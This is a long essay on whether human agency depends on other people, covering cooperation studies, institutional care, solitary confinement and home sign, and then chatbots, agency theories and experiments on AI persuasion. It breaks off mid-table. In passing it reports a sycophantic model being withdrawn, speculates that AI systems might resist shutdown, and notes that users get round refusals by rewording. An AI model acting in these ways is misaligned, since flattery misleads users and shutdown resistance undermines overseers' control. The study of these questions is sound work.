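The best-known experiment on joint goals is by Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006), in *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*. They tested 16 children aged 18 months, 16 aged 24 months, and three young human-raised chimpanzees. Each of the four tasks needed two players. In one, a player pushed up a cylinder and held it there while the other took out a toy, and transparent screens prevented either player from doing both. In another, the players pulled on both ends of a long tube to open it. The other two tasks were games without a prize. In one game, a player sent a block down a tube and the partner caught it in a tin can. In the other, the players bounced a block on a trampoline that collapsed unless two people held it. The chimpanzees had slightly different equipment and got food instead of toys.

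Once a game was going well, the adult partner stopped for 15 seconds and ignored whatever the child or chimpanzee did. The researchers classified each interruption by what the subject did for most of that time.

| During the interruption | 18 months | 24 months | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to re-engage the partner | 22% | 38% | 0% |
| Waited | 26% | 22% | 13% |
| Tried to do it alone | 29% | 22% | 54% |
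| Lost interest or played with the apparatus | 23% | 17% | 33% |

The figures are averages across individuals, and the difference between the two groups of children could be due to chance. Children who mostly did something else often still appealed to the man, for example by pointing at the cylinder or calling "Man!". Both age groups did this in about 60 per cent of interruptions, and every child did it at least once. None of the three chimpanzees did it in any of 22 interruptions, although in another study the same animals had asked people for help with containers they couldn't open.

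Warneken and colleagues concluded that the children had formed a joint goal with the man and wanted him to return to it. They admitted that they couldn't fully rule out another explanation, that the children treated him as a tool that had stopped working. But the children don't seem to have wanted only the toy, since 30 of the 32 tried at least once to put it back into the apparatus after getting it out. In a later experiment that Tomasello describes, children also tried to bring back a partner when they could have played the same game alone.

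Neither interpretation gives much support to the origin claim. A toddler who points at a cylinder so that a man will lift it already wants something, has noticed what is preventing it, and is trying to change that. These abilities may come from eighteen months of care, but the experiment didn't vary the care.

### What an agreement adds

Wanting a partner back is also different from thinking that he owes it to you to return, as Gilbert's two walkers do once they have agreed to go on together. Gräfenhain, Behne and colleagues (2009) looked for this difference in *Young children's understanding of joint commitments*. In one condition, an adult got the child to agree to play a game together. In the other, she joined in with what the child was already doing, without being asked. In both cases she then stopped playing. The 24 three-year-olds more often waited for her or tried to bring her back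 if they had agreed to play together. Two-year-olds didn't distinguish the two situations. In a second study, someone tempted three- and four-year-olds away from the game. The children more often acknowledged that they were leaving if they had agreed to play, for instance by looking at the adult or handing her the toy.

If two-year-olds try to bring back a partner whether or not there was an agreement, an 18-month-old's appeals are poor evidence that she feels let down. By three, an agreement also affects what children do for a partner. In *Three-year-olds' understanding of the consequences of joint commitments* (Gräfenhain, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2013), children either agreed to do a puzzle with a puppet or worked on their own puzzle beside it. Those who had agreed were more likely to wait for the puppet, help it, and take over its part when necessary.

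Three-year-olds seem to understand less about when a partner may leave. In *Should I stay or should I go?* (Bonalumi, Siposova and colleagues, 2023), a partner broke off a joint activity for either a selfish or a moral reason, and the 60 children reacted much the same to both. Adults would usually excuse someone who had to leave to help a person in trouble. So a child can hold a partner to an agreement before she has a good understanding of what excuses breaking it, which suggests that this part of accountability develops gradually.

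Most of these studies tested children in rich Western countries. Tara Callaghan and colleagues (2011) tested helping, pointing and collaboration in one-year-olds in rural Canada, Peru and India, and found mostly similar results despite large differences in how the children's parents raised them. Rebecca Koomen, Sebastian Grueneisen and Esther Herrmann (2020) tested Tomasello's idea about self-control more directly. They offered five- and six-year-olds in Germany and Kenya a second cookie if they didn't eat the first. For some children, the second cookie depended only on their own waiting, while others would get it only if a partner in another room also waited. In both countries, more children waited when a partner's cookie was at stake, even though the partner could have lost them the second cookie by not waiting. This is good evidence that cooperation can strengthen self-control on a particular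 occasion. But some children without a partner also waited, so self-control does not require a partner at the time.

### Apes that hand back the hose

Three chimpanzees are a very small sample, and these were about three to four years old. In *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025) used a tug-of-war with a garden hose, a game that suits apes better. The adult apes had to pull gently, because they could easily have won. After a few pulls, the person let go and stood still for a while.

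At the first interruption, 9 of 13 adult bonobos and 3 of 5 adult chimpanzees tried to restart the game, often by handing the hose back or jerking it through the mesh. None of the five infant bonobos did, though four tried in some later round, mostly by touching the person. The infants were about as old as the chimpanzees in the 2006 experiment, so age may explain part of the apparent difference between species. Heesen and colleagues warn that the apes might make such signals to anyone standing nearby. The study didn't test this with a person who stood still without playing first.

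In an earlier study, *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions*, Heesen, Zuberbühler and colleagues (2021) watched apes interact with each other rather than with human partners. They observed 25 bonobos and 25 chimpanzees in zoos for almost 1,300 hours and recorded what happened when something like a noise or a passing keeper interrupted two apes that were grooming or playing. The pair often resumed in the same place, and sometimes a groomer went back to the same part of the other's body. The researchers had expected pairs with weak bonds or very different ranks to resume more often, as people take more trouble to be polite to strangers and superiors, but they found no such effect.

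Tomasello has objected to similar bonobo studies, arguing that apes may return to a partner out of preference rather than commitment. Two apes that were enjoying grooming before a noise interrupted them will probably still enjoy it afterwards. He looks for evidence of commitment in what partners give up for each other. In one experiment, two chimpanzees worked together for food, but one of them could get her share halfway through. She nearly always took it and left. Children in the same position put off enjoying their reward and kept working until their partner had one too. This test is fair but demanding, since many human partners also leave early when it suits them.

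The thesis that agency depends on others would be weakened more if Tomasello were right that apes lack shared intentionality than if his critics were right. Chimpanzees open a door to let in a partner they need for a task, and they choose the more effective of two candidates. If they do this without shared intentionality, then choosing means to an end does not require it. If the critics are right, apes have both abilities, and the example does not show that one can exist without the other. In either case, apes grow up with their mothers, so they cannot show what an animal that had never had company would be like.

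An octopus's mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, and the octopus spends most of its life alone. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described octopuses off Indonesia that carry coconut shell halves across the sea floor, although this slows them down, and later assemble them into a shelter. These octopuses look a lot like the solitary builder. A defender of the thesis can reply that nobody knows whether an octopus has reasons or merely an inherited routine. But she then has to say what an animal without language could do to convince her, because if nothing could, she has assumed her conclusion.

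### The Bucharest trial

Researchers may not take children from their families to study how care affects development. In Romania, however, many small children already lived in state institutions, and the Bucharest Early Intervention Project could move some of them into foster families. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design. Starting in 2001, the project recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, and drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families that it had found and trained. The rest stayed in the usual care. The project also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own parents.

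The draw matters because adoptive families may prefer livelier children, who might have done better anyway. When children are assigned by chance, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the care. Foster care helped with some things. According to the review *Early stress exposure*, the foster children recovered more of their cognitive development than those who stayed behind, and leaving early seemed especially important. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that they were also less irritable at 16.

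The results for self-control were less encouraging. *Reduced Working Memory Mediates the Link between Early Institutional Rearing and Symptoms* reports that at 12 the foster children were no better than the others at holding things in mind, planning ahead or switching between rules, and were just as inattentive and impulsive. The researchers had found much the same at eight. Children with any history of institutional care did have worse working memory than children with none, and McDermott, Troller-Renfree and colleagues (2013), in *Psychosocial deprivation, executive functions, and the emergence of socio-emotional behavior problems*, write that early deprivation can harm such skills. But children did not enter institutions at random, so poverty, illness or a difficult pregnancy may also have contributed to the difference.

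Care may still make a difference to self-control. The project let families and the authorities take in children from the usual-care group. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* notes that many of them left institutions, so that by about age 12 the children in the trial had spent anywhere from 4 to 100 per cent of their lives in one. This would make any benefit of foster care look smaller. Two years in an institution may also have done damage that a good family couldn't undo.

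The trial is even less informative about initiative, because in a planning test the experimenter sets the goal and the child only has to work out how to reach it. Associative learning, which includes finding out which actions bring rewards, may be more relevant. The same study links deprivation to problems with such learning, and through them to depression. A child whose efforts seldom bring rewards might well try less, but this inference about initiative is a guess.

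The trial also did not compare company with isolation, because children in the institutions had staff who fed them and other children around them all day. The draw instead varied how much individual care they got. Even the worst-off were agents by any ordinary standard, since irritability at sixteen usually comes from wanting something and not getting it.

### Adults alone in a cell

Solitary confinement removes almost all company, but only from people who grew up with it. In 1983 the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian described 14 prisoners in Massachusetts who had trouble thinking and controlling their impulses. Some also hallucinated. The psychologist Craig Haney later wrote that some prisoners in long-term isolation lose the ability to start anything on their own. This is the most direct evidence that people need company to sustain their agency.

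But prisoners aren't sent to solitary at random, and a man may be there because a mental illness made him break the rules. Grassian's prisoners were also suing over their confinement, which gave them a reason to stress how bad it was. Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2020), in *Shedding Light on “the Hole”*, pooled studies that compared prisoners who had been in solitary with others who hadn't, and such comparisons can't fully separate the effects of solitary from existing differences between the prisoners. Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, examined whether mentally ill prisoners are more likely to be put in solitary and whether it harms them, because earlier studies had disagreed on both questions. One study in Colorado followed prisoners for a year and found that those in isolation got no worse than the comparison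 groups. Its critics objected that many of the comparison prisoners had spent time in isolation too.

Even if solitary confinement does cause the harm, the lack of company may not be the reason. Prisoners in isolation also have little daylight, exercise or activity, and guards decide when they eat and wash. Haney himself thought that prisoners stop doing things on their own initiative because the regime gives them almost no opportunity to. Hermits also lack company but have to decide everything for themselves, so comparing them with prisoners would be useful, except that hermits choose their solitude.

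Some prisoners remain very determined in isolation. Men in long-term isolation at Pelican Bay organised a protest in which about 30,000 California prisoners refused meals in July 2013. They did this partly by calling to one another between cells. The organisers' resolve counts against the claim that a person needs ordinary company to remain an agent, though a defender of that claim could reply that the men still found ways to talk.

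### Children who invent their own signs

Some children grow up with plenty of company but without a language they can use. Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign and who can't learn speech, even with intensive teaching. *Creating a communication system from scratch* describes how these children, known as homesigners, communicate by gesture. They prefer to point at things, but they also act out what they mean. A child might point at a jar and twist his hand in the air to ask his mother to open it.

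These gestures have structure. In 1998 Goldin-Meadow and Carolyn Mylander found that deaf children in America and Taiwan combined their gestures in similar ways, and that the children's gestures resembled one another's more than their own mothers'. Kita, Brentari and Goldin-Meadow (2025) compared how such children shaped their hands with the mothers' gestures, and argue in *Deaf homesigners can create the foundations of phonetics and phonology* that the children create a basis for something like a sound system. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* reports that adult homesigners also mark the difference between events that someone brings about and events that just happen. People who never learned a conventional language evidently have some notion of doing something, as opposed to something happening.

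A child tries to get a jar open before he and his mother have an agreed gesture for asking. If she hands him the jar still closed, he can change the gesture, and it is hard to see why he would do so unless he already wanted the jar open. This is a problem for the view that a creature needs a shared language before it can want something definite.

Home sign is much weaker evidence against the need for other people, because homesigning children do not invent their gestures alone. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* points out that they are as sociable as other children and work out their gestures with their families, dropping the ones that nobody understands. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* adds that they start from the gestures of the hearing people around them. A defender of the content claim could say that a family that keeps guessing at a child's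 meaning is enough of a community, and that the child and his mother are already building a shared language.

Even so, the lack of a conventional language limits what homesigners can think about. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested adult homesigners in Nicaragua who had jobs and handled money. The homesigners held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, but above three the number was often only roughly right. They can certainly want more money, but it is less clear that they can want an exact larger number of things, such as seven.

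## Whether an AI system can join or oppose a person's will

A deaf child who invents his own signs usually has a mother who is trying to work out what he wants, but many people now explain what they want to a chatbot that may not be trying to do anything. Suppose the warehouse worker types her plan for Friday into a chatbot before telling anyone at work. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict which words are likely to come next. It might produce a speech for the break room, a list of reasons why the strike will fail, or a refusal to help with industrial disputes. A co-worker who gave her any of these answers would be joining or opposing her.

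It is unclear whether a chatbot can join or oppose a person's will, partly because that seems to depend on whether it is an agent. How people treat it doesn't settle whether it is one. Sailors have cursed the sea as if it wanted to drown them, and slaveholders treated people as property while those people were planning their escape. Even if a chatbot is not an agent and everyone knows that, its replies could still change the categories and aims that people share. Unemployment figures, which nobody thinks are agents, affect what voters want from a government.

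### Agency as something people attribute

Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue in *Agents Without Agency* that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life, not a property of a person or a program. They hold that there is no fact about who is an agent beyond whom people treat as one, and that this can vary with the observer and the legal setting.

Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Speakers of some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw a rock" and "the boy fell", and in Samoan such marks give anthropologists clues about whom speakers regard as agents. They also cite an experiment by Fabian Anicker and a colleague, in which some people described ChatGPT as something like an agent after chatting with it, and others did not. This is good evidence that people differ in what they regard as an agent, but it does not show that the question has no right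 answer, since people also disagree about whether fish feel pain.

Timaite and Castelle take their account of the agency people attribute from the anthropological work of N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. It has two parts, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility means controlling one's behaviour, designing it for a purpose and foreseeing how others will react. Accountability covers praise and blame, entitlements, and obligations. Timaite and Castelle checked six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research against this account. All six included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any kind of accountability, since he thought others could expect an agent to return a favour.

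Timaite and Castelle suggest three questions for people who use AI agents, language models connected to software that lets them do things such as edit files or make bookings. Would you praise or blame the system? Can it really answer for what it did? Would you give it a present and expect one back? They think the questions sound absurd at present. Blaming a model that learns nothing after its release will not improve it. The model can always generate an explanation of its output, but the explanation may have little to do with what produced that output.

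The point about blame is already less secure, because *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025, a working paper updated in July 2026) describes methods that let a system adapt while in use. The test of gifts is too strict, since a tax inspector has to refuse gifts and is still an agent. The question about answering for one's conduct is the best of the three, but it concerns what the system can or cannot do.

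Timaite and Castelle also worry that if people come to see AI systems as agents, they may blame the system when something goes wrong and forget about the company that built it. Critics of legal personhood for AI call this "agency washing". But Timaite and Castelle cite research suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable. They want regulators to license AI systems for particular uses, as California did with self-driving cars, both granting and withdrawing permission.

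### Whether recognition could create an agent

If agency is nothing more than what people attribute, a company can make its product an agent by persuading everyone that it is one. Timaite and Castelle come close to accepting this. They think that researchers who test language models for deception assume from the start that a model has purposes, and they conclude that the models are agents, but "only for these researchers". If customers, newspapers and courts came to share that assumption about the company's product, it would be an agent for nearly everybody, and people who blamed it would not be mistaken. Timaite and Castelle could object that the company was escaping blame it deserved. They could add that nobody would keep blaming a program for long, because it can't pay damages or feel ashamed. But that second objection relies on facts about the program itself, and their theory was supposed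 to explain agency without such facts.

The slave could complain that he had been somebody the whole time, even though others did not treat him that way. A popular chatbot may be the reverse case, in which everybody treats it as somebody but nobody is there. Anyone who thinks this would be a mistake already believes that recognition can be correct or incorrect, and so that it responds to agency rather than creating it.

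Hegel's version of the status claim is more demanding because it requires recognition to be mutual. A million users confiding in a chatbot would not make it an agent unless it also recognised them. To do that, it would have to be able to take a challenge as a challenge, which a doll can't do however often a child scolds it. Unlike a doll, a chatbot replies to what the user has written, and it often changes its answer after an objection. It may be taking up the objection, or it may only be producing the kind of text people write when they take one up. Its users' recognition can't settle which, because on Hegel's view that recognition matters only if the system can take it up.

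Recognition might help produce that ability, as it may in babies. Companies pay workers to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce more of what the raters prefer. Unlike treating a doll as a partner, this process changes the thing being treated. A change in the model wouldn't by itself show that it had gained reasons of its own. If the ratings had given it such reasons, people's treatment of it would be a cause of its agency, as the origin claim says it is for humans, and not part of what that agency is.

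A parliament could make an AI system an agent in law, as parliaments have done with companies. Timaite and Castelle agree with legal scholars who think this is unlikely to happen soon. Being an agent in law would settle whom people can sue and who can own a bank account, but it would not change how the system works.

### Companies, libraries and powered suits

List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, defends the view, which Timaite and Castelle reject, that some non-human things really have agency. He argues that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as pursuing goals, and that if we need to attribute a property to something in order to explain it, we have a provisional reason to believe it has that property. Physicists accept gravity on similar grounds. A group of strikers does not qualify as an agent, because the aims of the individual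 workers are enough to explain the strike. List thinks some AI systems do qualify, especially those that make important decisions or operate fairly freely in uncontrolled surroundings, such as driverless cars.

It is hard to say whether a chatbot passes List's test. The warehouse worker may predict its replies best by assuming it wants to please her, but the test concerns the best scientific explanation, not the one most convenient for a user. An engineer might explain the replies better by looking at how the company trained the chatbot. A chess program is an easier case, since even its programmers will usually predict its next move best by asking what would help it win.

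Chai and Railton prefer to ask how much agency something has. They list seven capacities: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning, learning from mistakes, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef has a little agency, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Current AI agents have much more, although people still set most of their final goals and leave only the intermediate steps to them.

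Chai and Railton's example of AlphaZero bears on the origin claim. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing only against itself, and its developers reported that it played better as they removed human input. So a system can become very good at pursuing a goal without learning from anyone else's games. But AlphaZero's developers chose its games and defined winning, and winning those games is all it can be said to want.

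If List is right, an AI system could oppose a strike in much the same sense as a company can. He distinguishes this kind of agency from moral agency, which requires more and which an agent needs to be responsible for what it does. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or someone has arranged to take over the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his article, argues that the demand for moral AI is too onerous because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Either way, List's proposal shows that calling a system an agent need not excuse its makers, since the blame shifts only if the law allows it.

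Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, think it is a mistake to compare these models with agents at all. They compare language models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A price sums up much of what buyers want and producers can make, so buyers don't need to know the details. A language model likewise gives an incomplete but usable summary of a vast amount of human writing, which people can rearrange in new ways. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies. Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit, and think people see them as agents because people are used to learning from stories with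 invented characters.

On this account, the warehouse worker who reads five reasons why her strike will fail is reading the remnants of many people's opinions about other strikes. Some of those people fiercely opposed the strikes they wrote about, but none of them has heard of hers. She could have found the same arguments in a library. But a pamphlet can't answer her when she objects that the drivers at the next depot won their strike last year. The chatbot can produce an answer that fits her objection, perhaps one that nobody ever wrote down. In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue that it is a category mistake to expect large models to grow into agents with motives of their own. They point out that with enough access to a model and its training texts, one can trace an output back to particular authors. Although this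 shows where the material came from, it does not show that a reply to the worker's own argument is only a message from those authors, just as a lawyer's argument is not a message from the judges whose rulings she studied.

People disagree partly because they are describing different systems. Chai and Railton agree that a language model on its own is a statistical model of text that can act only in response to prompts. The AI agents that interest them also have software for planning, memory and using tools. When asked to buy a cinema ticket, such an agent may look up the programme, read some reviews, consider what the user has liked before and pay for a seat. Farrell and colleagues accept that artificial agents are possible in principle, but wrote in March 2025 that the systems of the time were very far from matching the human ability to revise their picture of the world and invent new goals.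 A system that buys tickets can fall short of human abilities in these ways and still have more agency than a library.

*What, if not agency?* (Demski, 2025) describes a third way of thinking about AI, an idea from a researcher called Sahil. An agent thrives almost anywhere, while a "co-agent" is something in which almost any person thrives. A robot superhero who solves everyone's problems would be an agent, and a powered suit that lets the wearer solve them herself would be a co-agent. Sahil wants people to build AI like the suit. He dislikes chatbots because they masquerade as human, and suggests saying that people "talkize" with them, by analogy with rationalizing, which looks like reasoning but is a poor substitute. One reader fairly asked whether any test, other than checking what the partner is made of, could distinguish talking from talkizing, and the new word does not provide one.

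A suit is among the things a deed needs in order to succeed, like Krause's air and yeast, and it neither joins nor opposes its wearer. But a suit that is slightly stiff in one direction will affect where its wearer reaches, and she may mistake this effect for her own preference. A worker can recognize a chatbot's objections to a strike and argue with them, but if her writing software completes her sentences in a more cautious tone, she has no objection to argue with. So an AI system that looks less like another person might be harder to resist, even if it is safer in other ways.

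### What it would take to join her

If the chatbot writes the worker's speech and offers to help with the leaflets, it supplies some of the help that, on the effect claim, she would otherwise need from other people. It may also send the message that brings thirty people to a meeting. But it can't stop work alongside her, because it doesn't work the Friday shift. And if a deed needs uptake, as a refusal may, something has to understand what she is doing, not merely react to it. Some deeds require much less, since a ticket machine can complete a purchase without understanding anything.

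Joining her as a partner would take more. Either of Gilbert's two walkers would owe the other an explanation for turning off, but the worker does not seem to owe the chatbot one when she closes the chat. If the system stops halfway through a leaflet, she may be annoyed, but she would probably type the request again, as she would retry a tool. The toddlers who pointed at a cylinder and called to their partner raised the same doubt, since they could have been treating him as a tool that had stopped working. Bratman's theory leaves more room for an artificial partner. Under it, each party needs plans that fit the other's and must be willing to adjust them along the way, and a system that plans and keeps track of her aims might come close.

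A partner's agreement also means little if the partner would have agreed no matter what. Chai and Railton mention a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI withdrew because an attempt to make it more agreeable had made it sycophantic and less useful. If such a system tells the worker that her plan is brave and well timed, she learns nothing about the plan. Hegel's master had a similar problem because the slave had to agree with him, although the slave, unlike the system, had opinions of his own that he didn't express.

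### Whether a refusal opposes anyone

A co-worker who says he won't strike usually has something to lose, such as his job or a month's rent. Many people feel that a chatbot's refusal is hollow because it has nothing comparable at stake. Sahil argues something similar. Living things look after the bodies that keep them going, but a perfect simulation of a person would try to keep its simulated body at the right temperature and ignore the temperature of the chip it actually depended on. Sahil therefore expects that for some time AI systems will resist being switched off only half-heartedly, like a person who cannot feel pain and knows she should see a doctor but never gets round to it.

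Demski finds the idea intriguing but isn't convinced. He thinks a little work would be enough to point a simulated person's concern at the right chip. He also suspects that people who can't feel pain come to harm because they don't notice their injuries, rather than because they don't care about them. One of his readers added that engineers could train a system on signals such as its processor's temperature, and it would then care about them in whatever sense the simulation cares about its simulated body. Chai and Railton think that any AI agent can have setbacks and gains in pursuing its goals, and that these work as punishment and reward when it learns. That gives a system something to lose in a thin sense, but it doesn't show that losing is bad for the system, and Chai and Railton see little reason at present to think that AI agents have experiences.

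Opposition probably doesn't require personal stakes, though. A retired colleague with a safe pension might come into the break room and argue against the strike because she thinks it will hurt the hospital that the warehouse supplies. She loses nothing either way, but she still opposes the plan. She cares how things turn out, and her later responses show this. If the worker comes back on Wednesday and calls the strike a day of reflection, she will see that it is the same plan and object again. If the worker shows her that the hospital has a month's supplies in stock, she may drop her objection.

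This suggests it is better to test whether the chatbot still refuses a plan when the worker rewords the request than to ask what the chatbot has at stake. Users have often got round a model's refusals by rewording. A refusal that holds through every rewording is closer to opposition than one that fails this way, and it resembles what Jørgensen and colleagues require of an agent, which has to respond rationally when circumstances change. But a mere barrier could also block every rewording, so the system should also give way to a good reason and hold out against a bad one. Systems probably differ a great deal in this, and the same system may do well with one kind of request and badly with another.

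Even if the chatbot doesn't oppose the worker, the company that trained the model may. If the company decided that the model should not help with industrial disputes, the refusal carries out that decision. The company can oppose her without having heard of her, just as a parliament that bans strikes opposes strikers it has never heard of. On List's view the company is an agent with a policy, and she can complain to it or use a competitor's product. This is another reason to follow Timaite and Castelle in asking who is behind a system, whatever one thinks of their theory of agency.

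A chatbot that passed the test would give the worker part of what a human opponent gives her. Its objections could show her that her plan was weak, or that she cared less about the pay than about the night shifts. She would also get recognition only if the system took her to be someone with a will of her own. The supervisor who quietly changed the rota had taken her intentions into account too, without recognising her. The chatbot at least addresses her and gives her something to answer. But if nothing in it takes her to be anybody, she gets the arguments without the recognition, and she may not be able to tell the difference.

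### A game in which the machine admits to being one

An AI system can influence what people think and want even if none of this is settled. Kennedy and Phillips (2023) make this point in *The Participation Game* with a proposed successor to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine does well if people can't tell it from a human. They adapt a parlour game called Categories. Four to six players draw a letter at random and get a list of about a dozen categories, such as foods, films and colours. Within a time limit, each player writes down a word beginning with that letter for every category. With F, *Fargo* would do for a film and fuchsia for a colour. The players then read out their lists, argue about doubtful words and decide by majority vote whether a word counts. An approved word earns two points if nobody else wrote it and one point otherwise. A rejected word earns nothing. The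 game ends after a fixed time, such as half an hour, or when someone reaches a set total, such as 21 points.

At least one of the players must be an AI system, and everybody must know from the start which players are human. To win, the system has to think of unusual words, defend them and attack other players' words convincingly. Kennedy and Phillips begin with typed conversation and imagine later versions with voices, video and eventually robots at the table. They claim that a winning machine could take part in deciding what belongs in a category, but not that it would think or understand. They also claim that people decide what counts as a film, a religion or a fair wage in much the same way, over longer periods.

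Suppose the category is religions and the system offers football. It points to the weekly gatherings, the songs and the relics in glass cases, and three of the five players vote for it. For that evening, a machine that nobody mistook for a person has widened the group's category of religion. It seems hard to deny that this could happen. But the score is a poor measure of it, because rare words earn two points, so a program with a large vocabulary could win without persuading anyone. It would be more informative to ask players how they would vote before and after the system's argument, and to check a week later whether they still called football a religion. Kennedy and Phillips propose the game but do not report that anyone has played it.

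Farrell and colleagues connect this with the work of the political theorist Steven Lukes, who counted influence over people's beliefs about facts and values as a third kind of power. This power matters to the thesis because of the content claim. If wants get part of their content from shared categories, whatever shapes the categories helps to shape the wants, even if it has no wants itself. Farrell and colleagues give an example from central banking. Before 2008, central banks described the economy with a few key variables and gave little attention to the housing market as instabilities built up in it. The variables were not agents, but officials who thought in those terms overlooked the danger. Similarly, a chatbot that describes low pay as a problem of personal budgeting could make a worker less likely to think of striking, without opposing a strike.

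Such influence raises the question of who should answer for it. Kennedy and Phillips compare several existing arrangements in which one party oversees another. Parents answer for small children, who are agents, and owners answer to some extent for their pets. The managers of a limited company answer for only part of what it does. Kennedy and Phillips note that the duties of AI developers are still uncertain and will have to become clearer as the systems develop. Legislators could impose such duties without a theory of agency, even if they were unsure whether an AI system is more like a child, a pet or a company.

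## Experiments with one person and one AI system

It would help legislators to know how much one AI system influences one person before they decide who should be held responsible for that influence. Experiments can measure this fairly well because researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a system, as the Bucharest project did with foster care.

An experiment like this can change several things about a person, and one can change without the others. After an hour with a chatbot, the warehouse worker's stated opinion might change, so that she says in a survey that strikes do more harm than good. Her choice might change, so that she comes in to work on Friday. She might also come to see her low pay as a budgeting problem, so that the company's profits no longer seem relevant. This last change is the closest to framing, and researchers could miss it if they asked only whether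 she supports the strike.

### Writing with an assistant that takes sides

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Whenever they paused, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept by pressing tab. For one group of these writers, the researchers instructed the assistant to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad. They did not tell the writers about these instructions.

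People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had about as large an effect in the other direction. Haste probably explains some of this, since people spent only about six minutes on the whole task and the quickest writers favoured the assistant's view most. But participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on their posts tended to favour the assistant's view.

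The assistant also affected the opinions people gave in a later survey. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45 per cent said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written without help. Both assistants shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a small effect. Few people noticed the slant, and even when the suggestions went against their own view, only 30 per cent said they were unbalanced.

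Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant simply convinced people with new arguments, because people's writing favored the assistant's view from the first sentence instead of shifting gradually. But the judges who rated the sentences recorded only whether each one called social media good or bad, not whether the writer had, for example, started thinking about friendship instead of bullying. So the experiment measured opinions, and any change in framing is a guess about how those opinions changed.

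*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments on 2,582 people, which Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others published in March 2026. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some got suggestions in favour of the tests from a later model, GPT-3.5, as they wrote. Others read the AI's arguments as a list before they started writing. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. So getting an argument as a suggestion while writing seems to have an effect beyond that of learning the argument.

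Opinions shifted even among the 30 per cent or so of people who accepted none of the suggested words. These people selected themselves, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But in the 2023 experiment, people tended to reject suggestions they disagreed with. If the same was true here, those who rejected every suggestion would have started out less favourable to testing than average, which makes it harder to attribute the shift to self-selection.

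In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those of unaided writers did not. Warning some people beforehand that the assistant was biased, or telling others straight afterwards, did not reduce the shift. This surprised Williams-Ceci, because similar warnings have helped against misinformation.

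She offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found that the assistant's arguments now came to mind more easily. The third would be a change in the considerations people find relevant. It would also explain why the warning failed, since being told that a suggestion is slanted doesn't make people forget it. But the experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

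### Suggested words and hiring decisions

An experiment on hiring came closer to measuring framing, because the assistant suggested words for describing a person and did not argue for a conclusion. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) asked 672 people to assess the CVs of "Jennifer" and "John", applicants for a financial analyst job. The assistant always suggested neutral words for John. For Jennifer, it suggested words people associate with men, such as "analytical" and "ambitious", words they associate with women, such as "approachable" and "supportive", or neutral words.

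People who saw the masculine words rated Jennifer as more competent, chose her as the leader and offered her a higher salary, but they were less willing to work with her. Liu and colleagues think this may be the familiar penalty for women who don't seem warm enough. The hiring was hypothetical, though, and some participants may have taken the suggestions as information about her. If an assistant seems to have read a CV and suggests the word "analytical", it is reasonable to conclude that the candidate is analytical.

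In a simpler experiment, reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), people judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed. The same doubt applies here, because the researchers had told them that the AI was trained for the task, which made deferring to it fairly reasonable.

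### A system that argues

Unlike an assistant that finishes sentences, a persuader openly tries to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

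| Persuader | Average shift beyond the comparison group, in points |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
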